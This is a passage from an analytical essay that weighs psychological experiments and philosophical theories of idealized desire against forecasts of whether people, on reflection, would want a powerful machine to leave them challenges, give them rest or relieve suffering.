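### When the money arrives

How people behave when they need money less is a useful check on what they say. David Cesarini, Erik Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) studied Swedes who had played the lottery. Chance decided who won and how much, so the researchers could use tax records to compare the later earnings of players who differed only in luck. Winners earned less immediately and for years afterward, but the drop was small. Someone who won a million kronor earned about 11,000 kronor a year less than they otherwise would have, or about 1% of the prize. The effect was similar for men and women, young and old, and people with different levels of education.

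That is a smaller response than we would expect if work were only a burden, but it doesn't show that the winners loved their jobs. A million kronor would replace only a few years of an ordinary Swedish salary, so most winners still needed to earn. Staying also let them keep their colleagues and routine, and some may have thought other people would disapprove if they stopped working.

In the United States, the nonprofit research group OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions, and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. A lottery decided who got which amount. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that those with the larger payment worked one to two hours a week less than the others and spent more of the extra time on leisure than on anything else. They did not end up in better jobs, and education did not clearly increase across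 the whole group, although some younger participants may have studied more.

This modestly supports the forecast of rest. Given a little freedom from need, people took a little more leisure, and few seem to have used it to attempt something difficult. But most kept working. Twelve thousand dollars a year is not enough to live on, and people knew the payments would end. Recipients in both countries, like the people without jobs in the other studies, still lived in a world that needed human work.

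### Effort with a reason

Christopher Hsee and colleagues (2010) asked 98 students to fill in a questionnaire, then wait fifteen minutes for the next one. The students could hand in the first questionnaire nearby and sit, or take it to a place several minutes' walk away. Either way, they got a piece of candy. When both places offered the same candy, only about a third of the students walked. When the candy differed, most walked, though neither kind was generally more popular. Those who walked reported feeling happier afterward than those who sat.

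Hsee's team concluded that people dread idleness but need a reason to be busy, though a flimsy one is enough. They found that busy people were happier even when the researchers had forced them to be busy. This is the best experimental evidence for restraint, because it suggests that people can benefit from activity imposed on them. The team even suggests that a government might make idle citizens happier by having them build useless bridges.

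We can't infer much from a walk across campus about whether people would choose a life of real problems. The students had nothing to lose, the walk was easy, and the alternative was sitting in a room they hadn't chosen. A man sitting on his own porch might enjoy the same fifteen minutes. The bridges would need builders who were either willing or lied to about what the bridges were for. Yudkowsky's test for a race, that its outcome has to be real, would rule out lying to them.

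Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola (2018) reviewed research on what they called "the effort paradox". People and animals usually take the easier of two routes to the same reward. But people also value things more when they have worked for them, and some activities, such as climbing mountains, attract people because they are hard. Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely (2012), for example, found that people would pay more for a plain storage box they had put together themselves than for an identical preassembled one.

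The extra value disappeared when people failed to finish what they were building or had to take it apart again. This is a problem for the view that challenge needs a real chance of failure. The possibility of failing may make success worth more, but a benefactor who left people real problems to solve would also have to take into account those who failed.

The people in these studies who seek out effort generally choose what to attempt, and most can stop when they have had enough. People who lose their jobs involuntarily have no such choice, and on average they suffer for it. None of the surveys found a sizable group who wanted an illness or a shortage left in place because it would be good for them. Yudkowsky and his allies may be projecting when they expect most people to want as much difficulty as they do. But many people enjoy some difficulty, such as keeping a garden or running a half-marathon,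 so critics would also be projecting if they assumed that everyone else wants only to rest.

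## What knowledge and longer thought do to wishes

Surveys and lotteries show what people want with the knowledge and time they have. Idealized reflection would give them more of both, so the most useful studies test whether people's answers change when they learn a fact, talk a question over, or don't know which answer would benefit them. No experiment comes near the year of thinking and fifty years of growing up in Yudkowsky's model, but small interventions may show in which direction reflection tends to move people's answers.

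### How well people predict their feelings

To choose between a life of challenge and a life of rest, people have to guess what each would be like, and they often guess wrong. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson have shown that people tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long an event will affect them, which is called the impact bias. According to *Using emotion to guide decisions*, people expect to suffer longer after a breakup than they do, and they expect more happiness from a higher income and more pleasure from a vacation than they get.

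*Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting* attributes the bias mainly to two habits. People focus on the central part of an event and overlook the rest, so someone who imagines winning the lottery pictures freedom and leaves out the taxes and the relatives asking for money. They also underestimate how well they will cope when something goes wrong.

Both habits probably make illness look worse than it is. Healthy people imagining a serious disease think of fear and pain and forget the friends and work a patient may still enjoy. With better knowledge, some people might find relief less urgent. But the same habits exaggerate what researchers would lose if a machine solved their problems. Psychologists have also found the impact bias in studies of tenure decisions, so the mathematicians who grieved over OpenAI's proofs may recover sooner than they expect. The habits can also make rest look better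 than it is, since vacationers who look forward to a sunset tend to forget the sunburn.

This bias may be less general than is usually thought. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* calls the usual conclusion too simple, because some studies have found that people underestimate their feelings or predict them accurately. People also predict more accurately when asked how strongly they will feel about a particular event than when asked how they will feel in general. A researcher might correctly predict how sad she would be whenever she thought of the problem she had lost, but misjudge how often she would think of it.

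These studies identify mistakes that more knowledge would correct, but they don't show what people would want after correcting them. Someone could know that she would get over losing her work within a year and still want to keep it.

### Living with a disability

The best-known evidence that outsiders overestimate other people's misery comes from research on disability. For a study published in 1999, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 people with a range of physical disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent, according to *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke*. Albrecht and Devlieger called this the "disability paradox", because people without disabilities generally expect such lives to be much worse. In an earlier study, the stroke researchers found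 that over 70% of stroke survivors rated their health as good or excellent, though most had some lasting disability.

Some of this could come from how people use rating scales. People may rate their health against that of others their age, and patients may answer differently when they know they are being asked as patients. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* concludes that such shifts can't be the main explanation. Healthy people also seem to misjudge disability, because they focus on what would change and underestimate how far people adapt.

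The finding still doesn't show that disability leaves people's lives as good as before. Nearly half of Albrecht and Devlieger's more seriously disabled respondents did not rate their lives as good. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* cites research in which becoming disabled lowered people's well-being, sometimes for a long time. The declines in that research were steeper for people who became disabled when young or old than for those who became disabled in middle age. People who say their lives are good may still want a cure.

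Which people were unhappy matters most for the choice between challenge and relief. According to *The silver linings of Parkinson's disease*, the more positive respondents had concentrated on abilities they still had or found new ways to cope, while the more negative ones often reported pain and fatigue. *A Matter of Taste*, a study of people with the nerve disease ALS who live with a feeding tube, argues that people who describe their quality of life are naming the good things they still experience. It rejects Albrecht and Devlieger's view that people weigh the good in their lives against the bad. It also argues that constant pain, exhaustion or an inability to communicate can prevent people from having good experiences at all.

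Learning more about disability should therefore make people less sure that someone who can't walk needs rescuing, and perhaps more willing to ask him what he wants. It should not make them less concerned about the woman with back pain that surgery can't fix. Some people who recover may also play down how bad their pain was, so it is unclear whether an idealized observer would remember it accurately.

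Other knowledge strengthens the case for relief. People can adapt to a disability only if they live long enough, and most of those who die of malaria are under five. Probably few people in rich countries know how many such deaths there are, or that about 66 cents a year from each person alive would close the funding gap. Closer knowledge may raise the priority people give to these deaths. The respondents in Ghana and Kenya, who came from areas where many young children die, put a much higher value on preventing a child's death than GiveWell's staff did. But the two groups differed in many other ways, and the staff presumably knew the statistics better. Nobody compared either group's wishes before and after they learned something.

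### Choosing without knowing your place

Longer thought doesn't make people fair, since someone can spend a year thinking of better arguments for his side. Philosophers have therefore tried to imagine choices in which people can't favor themselves. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they would be rich or poor. He thought they would make the worst-off person as well off as possible. The economist John Harsanyi had already imagined much the same choice and concluded that people would maximize the group's total well-being.

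In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) thought that philosophers could not settle this by introspection, so they put the question to students. They told each group of five that its members would receive incomes at random, and asked the group to choose the principle that would govern those incomes. A sample problem offered four distributions of yearly household income, each with five income classes. The averages below assume classes of equal size.

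| | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest income | $32,000 | $28,000 | $31,000 | $21,000 |
| Lowest income | $12,000 | $13,000 | $14,000 | $15,000 |
| Average | $21,600 | $20,000 | $21,200 | $18,200 |

Rawls's principle selects distribution 4, where the poorest household gets more than in any other distribution, and maximizing the average selects distribution 1. The students could also choose to maximize the average after guaranteeing everyone a minimum, or after limiting the gap between rich and poor. With a minimum of $14,000, they would get distribution 3, which gives the poorest household $2,000 more than distribution 1 and lowers the average by only $400. Moving from distribution 3 to distribution 4 would give the poorest household another $1,000 but lower the average by $3,000.

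The students first read about the principles and had to pass a test on them. In most versions of the experiment, each student then made four practice choices and drew a slip from a bag that assigned them an income class, which paid $1 for every $10,000 of income. Then the group discussed the principles for as long as it liked, usually with much more money at stake, and voted by secret ballot. If the members agreed unanimously, their principle determined their pay; otherwise, the experimenters picked an income distribution at random.

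Frohlich and Oppenheimer report 98 experiments at four universities in the United States, Canada and Poland. Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, roughly three out of four chose a guaranteed minimum with no limit on what anyone could earn above it. Ten chose to maximize the average, and only one chose Rawls's principle. The students' backgrounds seem to have mattered little to this choice. The guaranteed minimum was the most popular principle in both Poland and North America, although Poland was under a communist government and the United States under Ronald Reagan, and the Polish students had different attitudes to risk and different reasons for taking part. But North American groups set the minimum at about $10,000 to $11,000 on average, just above the poverty line the experimenters had in mind, while Polish groups set it at nearly $20,000.

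More time to talk may have helped the groups agree. Under the rule that required unanimity, all 76 groups that could talk for as long as they liked reached agreement. Seven groups failed, all of them in Poland, where the organizers had mistakenly made students vote after five minutes. But the groups with a time limit were all Polish, so something else about them could explain the difference.

The students' reasons resemble parts of both the relief forecast and the challenge forecast. Many wanted to make sure nobody went hungry or homeless, and one who hoped to be rich said, "I don't want the feeling that there are people hungry." They also wanted people to have a reason to work and a chance to do very well. Many worried that a generous minimum would make people stop working.

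That worry, and the complaint that someone has to pay for the minimum, would be much weaker if a machine could do the necessary work. The students were dividing income that people had to earn, so helping the poor meant taxing somebody else. If the minimum had cost nobody anything, they would probably have set it higher. This makes the experiments stronger evidence for relief than they first appear. They are weaker evidence for challenge, because freedom to earn more is an opportunity, and none of the students asked for hardship.

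The discussions averaged about 25 minutes, and a group could learn little in that time about what poverty is like. Hiding people's future incomes is also different from idealizing their wishes. Yudkowsky's conditions allow a person to go on caring more about her own children than about strangers, however long she thinks, whereas people behind the veil can't favor anyone in an income lottery because they don't know who will get which income. The experiments therefore suggest what people might agree to as a fair rule for everyone, which may differ from what each would want for herself.

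### An AI that helps the worst-off

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, ran a more recent version in which an AI gave the help. They recruited 2,508 people online, most of them living in the United Kingdom, for five studies of a tree-harvesting game. Each participant played in a group of four whose fields differed in quality, though the other three players were really bots. Participants chose whether an AI assistant would help those with the worst fields or harvest as many trees as possible by helping those with the best fields. Some chose before learning which field they had, and others chose after.

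In four of the five studies, people who chose without knowing their field were more likely to pick help for the worst-off. In the second study, which had 890 participants, ignorance multiplied the odds of that choice by 2.6. If half of the people who knew their field had chosen to help the worst-off, about 72% of those who didn't know would have done so. The odds ratio was much larger in the small first study, at 9.3, but that estimate was very uncertain.

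The researchers then tested whether people would stand by their choice by giving each player a new field and asking what they would choose in another round. Some now had a selfish reason to switch, such as players who had favored the worst-off and then drew a rich field. In the second study, 66% of these players kept to helping the worst-off if they had first chosen without knowing their field, compared with 30% of those who had known it. Among people who had chosen the largest total harvest, only about three in ten stuck with it when it stopped favoring them, whether or not they had known their field at first.

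This is the closest any of these experiments comes to Yudkowsky's condition that people be "more the people we wished we were". Many people would like to be fair, and a player who keeps a fair rule once it works against her is acting like the person she wishes to be. Players' explanations support this reading. In the first study, whether players mentioned fairness accounted for about half the variation in their choices, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% and political views for less than 3%. But standing by the choice cost players no money, because the second round was hypothetical. Even in the first round, the largest harvesting bonus was £1.50, and sessions in the first three studies averaged 11 to 21 minutes.

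The fifth study shows how fragile such results can be. When the researchers replaced the descriptions of the two principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of the harvests, the effect on people's choices disappeared. Weidinger and colleagues think people need words such as "disadvantaged" to start moral reasoning. If so, the descriptions helped people think. But if a few words can decide which principle people prefer, what they would want on reflection may depend on who describes the choices, which would widen the range of any forecast.

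The list of options mattered too. Weidinger's players could choose only between helping the worst-off and maximizing the harvest, and they favored helping the worst-off. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students had a similar principle on their list, but most groups preferred a guaranteed minimum. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing that option with AI. None of the five studies offered an assistant that left people to harvest their own trees, so the players never had to choose between getting help and going without it.

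### Judging which values are wiser

Reflection can change what people think is important, as well as how they divide things up. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to record such changes. They asked 500 people, representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation, what a chatbot should consider when answering one of three difficult questions. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and another from a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do his homework and spent all his time on his computer.

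A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviewed each participant. When someone answered with a slogan, it asked what good the slogan was meant to protect, or about a time they had lived by it, until it could write a short description of the value. GPT-4 then wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers recorded the step. They called the result a moral graph, a map of 85 values with 100 such steps between them.

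The participants agreed more than one might expect. The graph contained only one small loop of circular judgments. The researchers also showed participants where their own value had ended up, next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% thought its place was fair.

When Klingefjord and colleagues ranked values about abortion, "Informed Autonomy" rose to the top. Women who had considered an abortion themselves also named it more often than any other value. It rose only when the ranking followed chains of judgments, so that a vote for a value also strengthened the values people thought wiser. A simple count of votes moved it down slightly. This is modest evidence that reflection may help people recognize the wisdom of those with experience of a problem. The participants also thought it wiser for a chatbot to help people put their own understanding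 into words than to give them a list of viewpoints. Many people might want this kind of restraint, in which a machine gives information and leaves the decision to the person who has to live with it. But wanting to make their own decisions doesn't imply that people would want a machine to leave their diseases uncured.

The method suits Yudkowsky's idea of distance. People judge only whether one small step is an improvement, which they can do as they are now, although a long series of such steps might lead them somewhere they would never have guessed. The researchers hope a superintelligence could one day add steps of its own for people to check. But they instructed GPT-4 to write stories in which the change looked like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people either way. Stories about a tired surgeon who learns to value her garden and a bored gardener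 who retrains as a surgeon could presumably both persuade many readers. The median participant spent 15 minutes on the whole process, and all participants were in the United States.

Deliberative polls, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, allow more time. Organizers question a random sample of citizens, bring them together with balanced briefing papers and experts, often for a weekend, and then ask the same questions again. A poll like this could ask whether a powerful machine should leave people some problems. It would test the three forecasts more directly than any of these experiments, particularly if the sample included patients and carers as well as people who love their work.

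### The machine that most people refuse

Writers who defend challenge often say that people want to do things, not only feel as if they had done them. The classic evidence is a 1974 thought experiment in which the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, convinced that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. In a later version, he asked whether you would plug in for life, and added that everyone else could plug in too, so nobody would need you to stay. Most readers say no, and philosophers long took this to show that people care about reality as well as pleasure.

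If that is right, a simulated search for a cancer cure would not satisfy a researcher who wanted the real one. But people may refuse the machine for other reasons. Weijers argued in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that the best explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. People may prefer the life they have whether or not it is more real. Some also don't accept the terms of the thought experiment. When Weijers later tested Nozick's first version, 84% of participants refused to plug in, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused ignored part of the description, for example by worrying that the machine might break down.

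In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested the role of habit by reversing the question. He asked American students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole life in such a machine and could now leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose to return to their real life when they knew nothing about it. Only 13% did if they would wake up in a maximum-security prison, and half did if they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. If people cared about reality above all, nearly everyone should have left the machine, at least for Monaco. In *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still argues that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain why people refuse Nozick's offer.

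But reversing the question also reverses the bias, because the machine is now the familiar life. Leaving it may mean losing everyone the students think they know, a reason to stay that has nothing to do with pleasure. Weijers tried to avoid these problems by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with nearly all of his happiest moments in the machine. Asked what would be best for Boris himself, 54.5% of 82 people chose the machine.

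Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, pointed out that Boris was much happier in the machine, so people could have chosen it while still valuing reality. He rewrote the story so that both lives would be equally happy. Of 81 people, 73 said Boris should choose the real life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this study badly flawed because it did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had anticipated this objection. He replied that he had asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 had said the choice made no difference.

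The retests suggest that most people prefer a real life when all else is equal, but about half would give it up for a much happier one, at least when choosing for someone else. This preference for reality is weaker than the one Nozick's readers seemed to have. The results fit the forecast of challenge for games and puzzles, where choosing the real thing means giving up little happiness, and the forecast of relief for people who are miserable. They also make it hard to believe that many people would accept a painful illness because they wanted the search for its cure to be real.

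Status quo bias should make us cautious about other present wishes as well. People who have always worked may say they want to go on working partly because it is the life they know. One check is to imagine the change in reverse, much as De Brigard did. Smallpox is gone, and hardly anyone would bring it back to give a new generation of doctors the satisfaction of defeating it. But a mathematician might well erase a machine's proof from her memory, if she could, to go back to looking for her own. If the wish to keep a disease as a problem disappears when people imagine living without it, it was probably habit, but the wish to keep a theorem as a problem might survive.

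Long practice at thinking about such questions doesn't seem to make people much more consistent. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, described in the encyclopedia, philosophers gave inconsistent answers to different versions of the thought experiment and were only slightly more consistent than other people. Among those who chose reality, 46% of philosophers and 39% of laypeople misread or embellished the scenario. Philosophers may also have learned the standard answer from their textbooks. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that more thought alone would lead people to agree, but the philosophers were answering a questionnaire, and professional training in argument is not the same as spending a year on one question.

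### Growing older

No experiment can show what people would want after another fifty years of growing up, so the nearest evidence comes from comparing age groups. Older people are more likely than the young to say they want a calm life, which seems to favor rest, but they are also more likely to feel calm already. Lomas and Crabtree report that 68% of people aged 15 to 34 had felt calm for much of the previous day, compared with at least 80% in every group aged 55 and over, while enjoyment hardly varied with age. Among other possibilities, people may learn with experience that calm suits them and arrange their lives to have more of it, or they may come to prefer whatever life they have ended up with, as status quo bias would predict.

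The answers come from a single year, so the gap may also reflect differences between generations. Even if researchers questioned the same people over several decades, those people would have expected to die and, for most of that time, had to earn a living. A woman of 80 who wants a quiet life might still want one if she had the body of a 30-year-old and no bills to pay, or she might decide to learn the cello.

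## Whether the choice of idealization decides the answer

An 80-year-old might want a quiet garden, but if she had a younger body she might want to play the cello. To predict what she would want on reflection, we first have to decide which changes to imagine in her. She can't make that decision by reflecting, because it determines which version of her reflects. If one reasonable way of idealizing people leads them to choose relief and another leads them to choose challenge, any forecast of humanity's choice depends partly on which one the forecaster uses.

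### What a fully informed person would want

Philosophers had theories of this kind decades before Yudkowsky wrote about machines. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Someone who avoids doctors because of one rough examination in childhood might lose the aversion after thinking clearly about what doctors do. Peter Railton (1986) held that a person's good is what a fully informed version of that person would want the actual person to pursue. In his example, a traveler named Lonnie feels wretched in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids.

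The informed Lonnie is an adviser, or an "Ideal Advisor" in the words of Norlin (1995), and doesn't want a drink himself. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, criticizes the full-information theory but sees the appeal of making a person's good depend on something in her. A contented gardener who is told that her good is really hard work can fairly ask why she should care. On the full-information theory, she and a mountaineer can both be living well, so the theory doesn't favor challenge, relief or rest in advance. Rawls and Harsanyi, who disagreed about how a fair society would divide its income, both endorsed versions of the theory.

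The theory deals with one person's good at a time. A malaria researcher's informed self might want her to have ten more years of absorbing work, while a patient's would want the cure now, and the theory doesn't determine whose good takes priority. Yudkowsky's four conditions also cover what people want for strangers. But he takes the same step from an actual wish to an improved one, so objections to that step apply to his account too.

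One objection is that the more an idealization improves someone, the harder it is to say that the resulting wish is hers. Rosati (1995) argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. A patient might well doubt that this connection holds if the advice comes from somebody whom vast knowledge has changed beyond recognition. Shemmer (2011) discusses a similar worry in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*.

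### Asking someone who no longer hurts

An ideal adviser is usually calm, and people in a calm, or "cold," state underestimate how strongly hunger, fear or pain will affect what they want. People in a "hot" state, who are feeling those things, underestimate how much of what they want comes from that state. The economist George Loewenstein calls this the hot-cold empathy gap.

Jay Christensen-Szalanski (1984) asked a small group of pregnant women about anesthesia. A month before the birth, and again early in labor, they preferred to avoid it. During active labor their preferences shifted toward relief, and a month after the birth they shifted back. By then the women had been through labor and remembered the pain, though they no longer felt it, so ignorance can't explain the last change.

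Loran Nordgren, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Loewenstein (2011) found that people with an arm in ice water were more likely to call the use of cold in interrogations torture than people with an arm in lukewarm water. People who had taken their arm out of the ice water about ten minutes earlier gave similar judgments to people who had never put an arm in. Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman (1996) found that the pain patients remembered from a colonoscopy depended mainly on its worst and final moments, and that its length made little difference.

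After fifty years of imagined growing up, a patient would be far more than ten minutes removed from her pain. If she were well by then, she might hardly care whether the cure had come ten years sooner. The idealization would have made her wiser about most things but more careless about this one, which makes her more likely to favor restraint.

Calm people underestimate how bad pain is while it lasts. Studies of disability seem to show the opposite, but they concern a different mistake, in which outsiders overestimate how long a loss will dominate someone's life. Severe pain is among the things people adapt to least, so an adviser who is right to worry less about someone who uses a wheelchair could easily be wrong to worry less about someone with severe back pain.

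An obvious fix is to make the adviser feel the pain. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) quotes the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wanted a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting one's wish would be like. But someone in agony judges everything else badly, and might trade her savings, or a stranger's, for an hour without pain. Whoever designs the idealization has to decide how much the adviser should hurt while she thinks, and no fact about the world gives the right amount. It may be better to ask her both when she is in pain and when she isn't, and rely on the answers that agree. The women in the childbirth study changed their minds about using anesthesia, but presumably most of them would have agreed at every stage that the hospital should have it available.

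### Too many lives for one mind

To choose between challenge and rest in full knowledge, a person would have to know from the inside what it is like to be an explorer and what it is like to be a monk. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that no one could. If she lived the lives one after another, her memories of crossing Antarctica would make the monastery different for her than for a monk who entered at eighteen and never left. In Sobel's own example, someone who has experienced many first kisses can no longer find out what another would have been like for a person who had never kissed anybody.

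Suppose instead that she forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. Each life is then fresh while she lives it, but the person who finally compares them is neither the monk nor the explorer, and her memories of the other lives affect how she sees each one. If the monk and the explorer judge for themselves, each may prefer the life he knows, and we still need a way to combine their verdicts. Rosati also examined the supposed bird's-eye view of all one's possible lives, and thought the theory assumed it too readily.

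The difficulty affects the choice between challenge and rest much more than the case for relief, because most people can know they don't want cancer without having experienced other ways of life, such as a monk's.

Sobel also thought that the limits idealizing removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" (quoted in Murphy 1999). People value patience partly because they have to wait, and courage partly because they can be hurt. An adviser with unlimited time and nothing to fear might wonder why anyone admired either. This tilts the answer away from challenge, whereas a calm adviser's forgetting pain tilts it toward challenge.

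Sobel suggested that an adviser who knew everything might go mad, or think so little of our lives as to wish us dead. In *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of Sobel's argument on LessWrong, Gwern calls these ideas "obvious anthropomorphisms", since a powerful enough system need not have human moods. That is a fair point about a machine that models lives without living them. But the fewer human reactions the judge has, the less reason the woman has to accept its verdict as her own. In 2009 Sobel still thought informed-desire accounts were the most plausible ones available, though open to several serious criticisms.

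### Wishes that hardship has lowered

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the story to explain adaptive preferences, which are wishes that people have unconsciously adjusted to fit what they can get. The economist Amartya Sen cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5% of widowers said that they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, who were generally worse off.

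A machine that accepted what the widows said would have treated the men first. It would have made a similar mistake with the women Martha Nussbaum describes in *Women and Human Development* (2000). They lived in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, malnourished and without reliable clean water, and they seem to have felt no anger about it until a government program showed them that things could be different. Knowledge was enough to change what they wanted, but it may not always be. Someone who has learned over a lifetime to expect little can know all the facts and still feel that asking for more would be greedy.

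If an idealization only adds facts, people may keep wishes for calm, or for very little, that poverty produced. One that also removes the effects of deprivation might turn the same people toward relief, or toward ambition, but somebody has to decide which wishes to treat as effects of deprivation. A designer who loves difficulty could attribute a farmer's wish for a quiet life to exhaustion, while one who loves quiet could explain a miner's pride in hard work as his way of coping with the mine.

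Elster's distinction between sour grapes and character planning, in which people deliberately change what they want, helps with the traditions of rest. Epicurus practiced wanting less because he had concluded that he would live better. The widows near Calcutta probably made no such decision, but a survey answer would not show the difference.

The philosopher Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), warns outsiders against dismissing the wishes of people in hardship. She accepts that some wishes are bad for the people who have them and would change under better conditions. But she doesn't conclude that these people can't judge for themselves, because what looks like resignation is often a sensible bargain. A woman who always eats last may know quite well that she is hungry, and may be keeping the peace with in-laws who could put her out of the house. Khader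 wants outsiders to work out with her what should change. A machine could follow that advice by feeding the household and asking her again, and it would learn more this way than from any model of what she would say if she were free.

### The forager and the mathematician

*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a LessWrong post, compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to kill game and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to settle a conjecture about patterns on a grid. The same person might have become either, depending on where he grew up. The post concludes that there is nothing a person "really" wants apart from his circumstances. Teaching the hunter everything might well create a wish to do mathematics, but it would not uncover one he already had. He might also stop caring about hunting once he could buy meat in a supermarket.

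The choice of idealization especially affects whether people would choose challenge, because difficulty depends on ability. Noughts and crosses can absorb a six-year-old but not an adult. If a malaria researcher becomes so clever that she can find the cure in an afternoon, she no longer has a reason to want the problem left to her for ten years. An idealization that gives people much greater intelligence could therefore make it seem that nobody wants the challenges people want now.

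A reader of the post replied that the wiser selves only have to say what the present person should want, not what they want for themselves, much as the informed Lonnie advises the thirsty one. The reader might recommend a film he had enjoyed without wanting to see it again. This answers most of the objection. A mother can see that a jigsaw is right for her daughter even if she could finish it herself in a minute, and a cleverer self could likewise advise leaving a theorem for someone who would love to work on it.

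This didn't satisfy the post's author, who thought the mere existence of a machine that could answer every question would reduce the value of research, because any question still open would be open only by humanity's choice. Another commenter suggested that the machine could refuse to solve one problem until humanity had solved a different one. That might suit mathematicians, but if the machine were withholding a cure, patients would have to wait while other people worked on the other problem.

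A third commenter imagined a human designing a utopia for dogs, in which they would live forever, lose their interest in dominating each other, and perhaps learn to make art. Dogs want to be top dog and gorge on raw meat, but the commenter guessed that they wouldn't complain afterward. Someone replied that we should not confuse what they "would not complain about after the fact" with what they would willingly choose. Similarly, if a machine made people content with ease or grateful for hardship, their contentment or gratitude would not show that they had wanted it.

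All this assumes that the greater ability is only imagined. If the machine really made the researchers far cleverer, they could find the cure themselves before many more patients died. The conflict between challenge and relief over this disease would then almost disappear, though finding the cure would no longer take the researchers a whole career.

### Why idealize?

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why anyone who thinks that our wishes make things good for us should want to improve those wishes first. He compares this to looking after a watch. We charge the battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a charged watch is more likely to be right. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch couldn't be wrong, even with a flat battery. Similarly, if relief is good for a patient whether or not she wants it, it makes sense to inform her and clear her head to help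 her see that. If relief is good for her only because she wants it, her present wish would seem to be as good as a later one.

Enoch suspects that people idealize because actual wishes give embarrassing results, and that they pick the conditions that make the results look right. This is the projection objection again, applied to the method instead of the forecast. Writers might build their own view into what sounds like a neutral description of wisdom. One who thinks relief obviously comes first might require the ideal self to feel everyone's pain, while one who prizes challenge might require it to take a long and tranquil view of life.

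Sobel thinks a better reason to idealize is that knowledge improves a wish by making sure it is really about its object. Suppose someone doesn't want pineapple but has never tasted it. Her wish is about pineapple as she imagines it, not as it is. The designer of a careful taste test could have her clean her palate between samples without knowing which fruit she would like best. Enoch argues in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that this defense fails.

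Even if Sobel is right, his reason covers only part of what Yudkowsky asks for. It supports giving people vivid knowledge of what malaria and research are like, but it doesn't obviously support making them less hateful or imagining that they had grown up together, because a man full of hatred may know exactly what he wants. The philosopher Dorsey argues that both sides have overlooked that idealizing can play very different roles. Telling Fred which box holds the diamond helps him get what he already wants, while removing his hatred of Steve changes what he wants.

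Yudkowsky defends the larger changes by saying that people would choose them. He says the extrapolation should go "as we wish that extrapolated", and should include a desire only if the person would want it included. This works when a person's wishes about herself are clear. If she wants to be both braver and gentler, somebody has to decide which wish prevails when they conflict. And a man who would rather never hear a contrary argument could get an extrapolation that keeps him permanently ignorant.

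We can't reject that method on the grounds that he wouldn't choose it if he were wiser, because to know what he would choose if he were wiser, we need a method of making him wiser, which is what we were trying to pick. Requiring the final self to approve of the method doesn't help much, since a brainwashed man approves of what happened to him. Full information doesn't determine how to weigh a child's fever against a stranger's vocation. A person might also reach a different conclusion if she read the letters of bereaved parents before the memoirs of great scientists rather than after. At some point the designer has to decide that a certain process is good enough to trust, and that decision is itself a value judgment.

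Hardly any sensible method of idealization would leave people wanting children to die of malaria, but many sensible methods might give different answers about how hard a good life should be. So the choice of method probably matters less for whether relief comes first in grave cases than for how much challenge or rest people would want after that.

### Plain errors and short steps

Someone impressed by these difficulties could give up on idealizing and simply give people what they ask for. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a blog post about moral relativism, explains that if holding an attitude were enough to make it right for you, you could never be mistaken, and there would be no point in thinking anything over. Fred, for example, would have no complaint about the empty box, because he could not have been mistaken in wanting it.

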